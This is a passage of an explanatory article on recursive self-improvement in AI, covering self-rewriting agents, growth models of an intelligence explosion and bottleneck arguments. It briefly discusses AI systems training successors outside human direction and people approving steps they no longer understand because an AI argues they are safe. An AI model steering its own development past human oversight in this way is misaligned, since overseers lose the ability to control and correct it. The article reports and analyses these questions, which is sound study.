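# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and the argument that a few companies should not control it

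## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which an AI system helps build a more capable AI system, which then helps build the next one. This help can range from a programmer using last year's chatbot to write part of the code behind this year's, to a system designing and training its successor with no person doing or directing any of the work. People use the term for both extremes and for most things in between, which explains much of the public disagreement about whether RSI is happening.

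The idea goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps getting faster because machines are producing it. This loop starts only once a machine outdoes every human designer. Before that point, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from a "symbiotic" partnership between people and machines. That is closer to what AI companies do today, so much of the modern argument about RSI concerns partial cases that Good's definition leaves out.

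### A program that rewrites itself

Later writers often imagined the whole loop running inside one program. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, used the term "seed AI" for a program that starts with modest abilities and becomes capable by rewriting its own source code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the most precise version of this idea, the Gödel machine, in the same years.

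As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, sets it up, the machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and the quantity it has to maximise. Typically that quantity is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

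$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\,\Big|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time step $\tau$, $t$ the present moment and $T$ the end of the machine's life. The expectation is taken over $\mu$, which describes how the environment may respond. The searcher goes through pairs of replacement programs and candidate proofs until it proves that switching to the replacement now gives a higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

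Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, which might find a better rewrite later. So a proof that switching now is better also proves that waiting is not worth it. Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite is globally optimal depends on this.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every sound formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many more. For modern AI, the practical problem is worse than this logical one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the task, and nobody can derive that from axioms, so the tool has to be tried.

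### The company's pipeline as the "self"

Current AI does not look much like a program that could rewrite itself in Schmidhuber's sense. A large language model is made through an industrial process and consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that training sets and nobody edits by hand.

To build a model, a company first collects and filters text, code and images, and has older models write some of the material. In pretraining, the new model learns to predict the next fragment of text in this collection, as the training software adjusts its weights a little after each batch. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must pass certain tests. A grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Evaluators then measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. All of this runs on thousands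 of specialised chips and the software that drives them, including kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic. Finally, engineers wrap the finished model in a harness, which is code that turns it into an agent by giving it the tools, memory and instructions to carry out a task.

AI can now do some of the work at nearly every one of these stages. It can write training data and training code, grade answers, watch a run for faults and tune kernels. It plays a smaller part in deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research defined by the research organisation Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Between January and August 2026 the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

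AI research automation is the usual name for AI doing tasks that human researchers and engineers used to do. When people in the industry talk about RSI, they mostly mean this automation feeding back on itself, and the "self" that improves is the company's whole development pipeline, including its staff and chips. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, makes the same point and adds the condition that improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for making the next. A rising share of work done by AI does not by itself show that this is happening, and neither does a better score on a component that has no bearing on research.

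### From writing code to training a successor

One can sort the cases by how much people still decide.

At the lowest level, AI writes code and people say what code they want. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested settings one at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally have taken two to three days.

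One step up, AI runs experiments that people have chosen, with the goal and scoring fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a gain in real training speed, since the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

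At the next level, AI chooses the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem from safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The rubric seems to me the larger qualification, because deciding how to score a problem is already much of the judging that research requires.

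Full RSI, the highest level, is a closed loop in which AI trains its successor alone. No company reports having done it, and Anthropic's timeline dates it "20XX?". Small imitations do exist. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user and in a single prompt, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so with no further help, but the new model was far weaker than the system itself, so it was not a successor. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for self-improving agents, an agent did improve on itself. It scored 82.0% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, then 85.0% after changing its own harness, and 88.0% after also writing 48 training examples and training its model on them. But 48 examples can only adjust an existing model, and in the same experiments gains on the target test sometimes came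 with losses elsewhere.

The boundaries between these cases are unclear. In October 2026, a working group that included the computer scientist Conitzer was supposed to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable, but it soon found that it had to settle what counted as RSI. For example, does it count if AI does everything except supply more hardware or approve each proposed step? People may keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. A helpful taxonomy, cited in *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, classifies systems by who can stop an update rather than who does the work. People may review every update (human-in-the-loop), let updates through automatically while keeping oversight and control of deployment (human-on-the-loop), or not intervene at all (closed-loop). A laboratory where AI chooses every experiment could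 therefore still be human-in-the-loop if a person approves each change.

### Two partial loops from 2025, and what followed

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program that scores results, called an evaluator. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores them, and only the best correct programs go back into the pool used for the next round.

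Google applied AlphaEvolve to its own AI work. It sped up one kernel used in training Gemini, Google's main model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, Gemini helped speed up its own training, though only slightly. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved around 5%. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit change that Google adopted for an upcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU, and according to Google Cloud it found a way to schedule data-centre jobs that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

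People chose these targets and supplied the evaluators, which takes considerable work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for, because they discovered a problem's hidden constraints only as results came in. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had listed further uses, including more TPU design work, a 20% cut in surplus data writes in Google's Spanner database, and a doubling of training speed for a large model at the payments company Klarna. These uses apply the same arrangement to more problems, and I would not call them a tighter self-improvement loop.

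The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, is closer to the older idea of a program that edits itself. Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test. They started with a deliberately simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then runs the offspring on a coding test and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

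After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the changes were mundane, such as viewing a file by lines instead of whole. Another was to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Stronger evidence of recursive improvement comes from a comparison run in which the original agent made all the modifications and never got better at making them. Gains in that run tapered off early, so some of the progress in the main run came from agents getting better at improving agents.

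However, the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for making the modifications), the tests, and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents all stayed the same. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The resulting agent matched the best open-source agent designed by people but did worse than the best proprietary ones.

Researchers have since loosened several of these restrictions. Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and a system called SIA can update its model's weights as well as the harness, according to the survey of such agents in *RecurSciBench* (2026). In the most careful recent test, described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the company Weco AI let a system named AIDE² rewrite the harness of a research agent for eight days. Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites passed a check on hidden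 data, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The loop is less recursive than the title suggests. In the main run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting, and the agents it revised never took over. When Srikanth and colleagues put a discovered agent in charge, it also produced improvements, but they could not tell whether it performed better or worse than the human-built one, because the results were noisy and more runs cost too much. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses a stricter definition, cited in *ReSI* (2026), under which a system is recursive only if each version is better at optimising the versions after it. AIDE² is a very good automated engineer, but it has not yet been shown to meet that definition.

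### Why people disagree about whether it has begun

Anthropic and OpenAI define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Anthropic means an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from June, defines RSI more broadly as "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI" and reports early signs of it in current systems. By September, OpenAI was also using the term "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely. It places two systems between this broader sense of RSI and full RSI. The first is an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction and which OpenAI says it now has. The second is an automated researcher, planned for March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as able to set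 its own research questions.

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report printed in the Los Angeles Times, found the same split across the industry over what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some companies include any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others include only a fully autonomous process. Elon Musk said in March that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but conceded that the process was not fully automated. Anthropic used similar wording to describe a possible future rather than current practice, writing that each Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

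Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new track, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as Ball knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI, at a large and growing scale, and almost none of strong recursion.

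The distinction is a good one, but the "weak" category is very broad. Unlike the smith's iron, the Claude agents that designed every experiment in the supervision study took over decisions from people, yet they still count as weak because people set the problem. Ball insists that human control must be real, not just nominal. If people approved work that nobody understood, their control would fail that test, even though the process would look like weak recursion from outside.

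Two engineers could agree on every fact about the Gemini kernel, disagree about whether RSI has begun, and both be right, because they define the term differently. One could say that RSI has gone on for years. AI made training the next AI cheaper in 2025, and well before that, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the AP, developers were using each generation of models to write code for the next. The other could say that RSI has not begun, because people picked the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to train the next Gemini.

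The definition of RSI determines what a rule about it would cover. A ban based on the wide sense would apply to a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code, while a rule based on the narrow sense would apply only once no person is doing or directing the work.

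## The case that improvement would compound

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun can still agree that its importance depends on whether the gains shrink from one round to the next, until progress looks ordinary again, or hold steady or even grow. Good expected them to grow. His argument was short and partly intuitive, and later writers have turned it into a model in which the outcome depends largely on one number.

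### Good's inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can.
2. The better machine would also be a better designer, so the step repeats.
3. The gains do not shrink so fast along the way that they add up to little.

Good argued for the first premise. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text, and the third premise is missing. Without that premise, an explosion need not follow, though Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, that machine designs one 5% better again, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker and the series never ends, but no machine is ever more than about 21%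 better than the first.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument with this gap in mind. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a human decision to prevent that step.

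To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relied on what he called a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in ability yields at least as large a gain in the ability to make further gains. The whole argument depends on this premise. If it holds, a machine 10% better than its maker can build one at least 10% better than itself, and 49 such steps give more than a hundredfold improvement. The thesis needs to hold for only one self-amplifying capacity, not for intelligence in general, provided that other abilities tend to rise with that capacity. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate today.

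Chalmers knew that diminishing returns could defeat the thesis. He replied that fairly small differences in ability between people, such as Alan Turing and an average person, seem to produce large differences in what they can design. This evidence is suggestive at best. Turing's example shows that talent matters a great deal at a given moment, when a field is new, but it has little bearing on whether the next improvement will be as easy to find as the last.

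### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the premise as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which then let it think more or better. Yudkowsky called the gain the "return on cognitive reinvestment" and looked to history for evidence of its size.

One of his cases was human evolution. The brains of our ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Natural selection kept producing improvements in that time without becoming a more capable process itself, which Yudkowsky took as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Another was Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do. Human engineers kept it going with brains that ran at the same speed throughout, so he asked what would have happened if the engineers had been running on the chips.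 He treated none of these cases as decisive. He wanted each side of the debate to write down its assumed returns as a curve that could be tested against history.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked through the chip example in 1985, and Ord retells it. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and the researchers are themselves programs, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite, which is absurd. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but real chip progress has needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate. A usable model has to weigh the growing workforce against the growing difficulty of each doubling.

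### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example of this contest. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI software efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

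If the second doubling needs only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the work keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. So progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice the work of the last, and slows down if it needs more.

Eth and Davidson call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because the chips stay the same throughout. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the software feedback loop from two others, which work through better chip technology and through making more chips. The software loop is the one to watch first, because an improved program can start work on research at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

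Economists already had an equation for the contest. It goes back to a theory that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In the form that people now apply to AI, it reads:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}\,A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of AI software, which is easiest to think of as efficiency. When $A$ doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of $A$, for example 10% a month. $L$ is research effort and $k$ is a constant.

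The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles the pace of progress. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 52%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 0.5$, every doubling of software cuts the pace of a fixed group of researchers by about 29%.

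While people do the research, $L$ depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, $L$ rises in step with $A$, because more efficient software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Putting $L = cA$ into the equation, where $c$ is another constant, gives:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,c^{\lambda}\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth gets faster as software improves, and if it is smaller, growth gets slower. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the threshold is 1. This is Chalmers's premise in a form that one can measure. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the exponent $1 + \lambda - \beta$ instead, which also has its threshold at 1 but otherwise takes different values.)

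Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly how fast Eth and Davidson think AI software was improving when they wrote. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

| $\lambda$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Pace after ten doublings, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 | about 45 months | 2 times |
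| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 60 months | the same |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.11 | about 100 months | about a third |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every row. Even with $r$ at 0.7, a closed loop achieves this in a little over eight years, although it slows down throughout. An $r$ above 1 may not feel like an explosion for some time. With $r$ at 1.2, the first ten doublings take nearly four years, and progress is then only twice as fast as at the start. The next ten take about 22 months and the ten after those take 11. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into about 90 months.

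The ratio $r$ determines whether progress speeds up. How soon anyone would notice depends on the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and on the length of the first doubling, so two people who agree on $r$ can still disagree by years about the timing. In their illustration, Eth and Davidson assume that full automation has already cut the first doubling to one month, and they ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting $\lambda$ at 1. With $r$ at 0.7, the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year before progress tails off. With $r$ at 3, they take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

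### What the infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity these equations produce when $r$ is above 1. Software must run into some limit eventually, and the model will stop fitting before then. He also finds a problem with the mathematics itself, which treats improvement as continuous. In practice, each new AI must be finished before it can help make the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

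If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however large each gain is. For capability to become infinite by some date, the generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

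This still allows explosive growth. Suppose each generation's level equals the previous level plus its square. Starting from 10, three generations bring the level to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. The level stays finite but grows faster than any exponential, and Ord regards such growth as the default when returns are high and generation times have a floor.

Ord's other reservation is that the model may understate what would happen. If $A$ stands for efficiency, the model describes a labour explosion, with ever more AI researchers who are no cleverer than the first. Since they could also work on making AI cleverer, Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound. Modelling the growth of intelligence itself would require a unit of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Conitzer complains more broadly that researchers lack a clear framework even for thinking about what a loop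 that took off would produce.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI does research on its own, because people have been improving software for decades. Suppose research effort in some field has doubled every twelve months and software efficiency every nine. Each doubling of effort then came with about 1.33 doublings of software efficiency, so $r$ is about 1.33. If AI systems can substitute for human researchers, the same ratio should apply to them.

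Epoch AI made estimates of this kind with a fuller statistical model, as part of the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Eth and Davidson rely on them. The measure of effort is the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, the measure of progress is how much computing it takes to train a system to a given level of performance, and the central estimate of $r$ is 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields vary widely:

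- computer chess, 0.8
- linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, 1.1
- the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 1.6
- solvers for logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems, 3.5

Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate for computer vision because that field is closest to current AI. They add that preliminary internal work at Epoch suggested $r$ is at least as high for language models, and they conclude that $r$ is probably above 1.

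Eth and Davidson acknowledge a mismatch in the vision estimate. Epoch measured the compute needed to train a model, but the closed loop depends on the compute needed to run one, because $L$ rises when the same chips can run more copies. The two have probably moved together, but not exactly. According to figures that Eth and Davidson collected, the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, while the amount of text that a dollar buys at a given quality had doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Their six-month figure is a compromise between these two rates.

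### Why AI researchers could outnumber human ones

The value of $r$ determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research. The starting speed depends on how much more work AI can do than the people it replaces.

The largest advantage is that AI can be copied. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that this number was probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier model of early 2025, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, they guess that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software, most of them far from the frontier.

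Copies can also work faster than people and without stopping. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reported in June 2026 that AI models took about 30 minutes to do some research tasks that take people hours. Speed helps more than extra researchers when each step depends on the result of the one before, because those steps can't be done at the same time.

When a company trains a model to do something new, every copy can also do it, whereas each human researcher has to start from the beginning and spend years in education. However, what one copy works out during a task does not reach the others until someone records it or trains it into the model.

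These advantages do not require brilliance. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then handed the job to an AI agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes in about a week. According to the Hindustan Times, Karpathy said none of the agent's changes was particularly novel, but he had missed them and they added up.

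It is less clear how many copies it takes to match one good researcher. Eth and Davidson note that the first AI able to do all the work might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as the frontier companies employ now. They expect this thinking time to fall quickly afterwards, and think the extra labour might cut software's doubling time to a month or two.

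Some of the acceleration would come earlier, while people still did part of the work. A January 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, quoted in the Hindustan Times, describes a view in which the productivity boost grows from ten-fold to a hundred-fold to a thousand-fold as AI does more of the work. Simple arithmetic gives the same figures. If AI does 90% of the work in almost no time and people still do the remaining tenth, the whole job goes ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks.

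### How much progress in how short a time

In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden combine these pieces in a model of what happens after AI has fully automated AI research. The main inputs are the initial speed-up, the value of $r$, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They run the model many times, drawing each input's value from a range.

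Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. "A year of progress" means a year at recent rates, including the part that came from more computing power, so software improvements have to make up for that part too. They add that growth in computing power would bring further progress.

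The distance to the limits matters because $r$ has to fall below 1 at some point. Davidson and Houlden allow for between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains, so the upper end of their range is ten billion times the lower end. They asked various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain and had others review the guesses. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that a wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions, would be reasonable. The 60% and 20% are best read as informed guesses that a model has made consistent with one another.

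The two Forethought papers are also not separate evidence about $r$. Davidson and Houlden state that both draw heavily on Epoch's 2024 estimates.

### The paper of 28 September 2026

The most prominent statement of the case so far has 22 authors, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek press report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper partly restates their argument with more signatories and newer numbers.

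Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mainly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could compress years of progress into months or less. They say preliminary evidence suggests such an intelligence explosion is possible, but they do not say it is likely or give a probability.

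Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough computing to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands whom frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems do, which Eth and Davidson were unsure about in 2025.

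The values for $r$ come from a later analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Averaging across the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress reaches that speed after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

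The 17-month estimate could be too short or too long. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues themselves list as a source of diminishing returns. Capping $\lambda$ at 1 and keeping $r$ the same would raise the estimate to about 23 months. But they also start from today's pace, which leaves out the speedup from going from thousands of researchers to millions. If that speedup shortened the first doubling to one month, as in Eth and Davidson's illustration, the estimate would fall to about four months.

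Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. The 90% intervals for $r$ in the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, and that count can be too high or too low depending on where one draws the boundary of a field.

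A more serious worry is that computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because more computing power was available. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when used with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If many improvements are like that, $r$ would be lower in a loop with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case the argument is about.

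Accounting for other omissions would raise $r$. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better harnesses. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Economists have tested the underlying equation only on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

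The paper names three frictions besides diminishing returns: limits on computing and data, tasks that resist automation, and work that takes time, such as training runs. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on these as mixed, indirect or missing. They also say that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to start an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

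More data may not bring the two sides together. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, and warned that people with different assumptions about how AI research works could interpret the same new data differently. Better estimates of $r$ would at least leave less room for conflicting interpretations. According to Chan and colleagues, such estimates require figures on how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, and much of the data needed to judge the risk of an explosion exists only inside the companies.

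## The case that bottlenecks would hold it back

The growth model has only one input, research effort, and AI can supply all of it. Real AI research also needs chips, data, time and judgement about what to try next. Most sceptics argue that one of these would run short.

These arguments, if correct, lead to different conclusions. If $r$ is below 1, there can be no explosion, however good AI gets at research. A shortage of chips might only limit an explosion's speed, and slow adoption might only delay its effects on people outside the AI companies.

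### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works, and those experiments require chips. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, but once that waste is gone, adding more researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this the best objection to his own view and sets it out as an economist would. With equal weights on compute and labour, the formula is:

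$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ the compute available for research and $L$ the research labour. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y=\sqrt{KL}$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows, so with $K$ fixed at 1 the pace can never exceed $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

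| $\sigma$ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

A ceiling of 16 would still be drastic, because software would gain more than a year's progress every month. That pace would not last, since extra labour could no longer make up for the growing difficulty of new ideas. The ceilings also depend on the assumption that compute and labour carry equal weight. At $\sigma = 0.8$, the ceiling drops from 16 to about 5 if compute carries two-thirds of the weight, and rises to 81 if it carries one-third.

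Writers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson was answering, took a $\sigma$ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson doubts that manufacturing data are a good guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of having cleverer or faster ones. Given time, firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful, which pushes long-run estimates of $\sigma$ towards 1. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

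Davidson also objects that, with a $\sigma$ of 0.7, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could not speed up progress tenfold, which he finds implausible. He reached this judgement by thinking through with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, and he admits that a sceptic could simply reject it.

### Two answers from the same data

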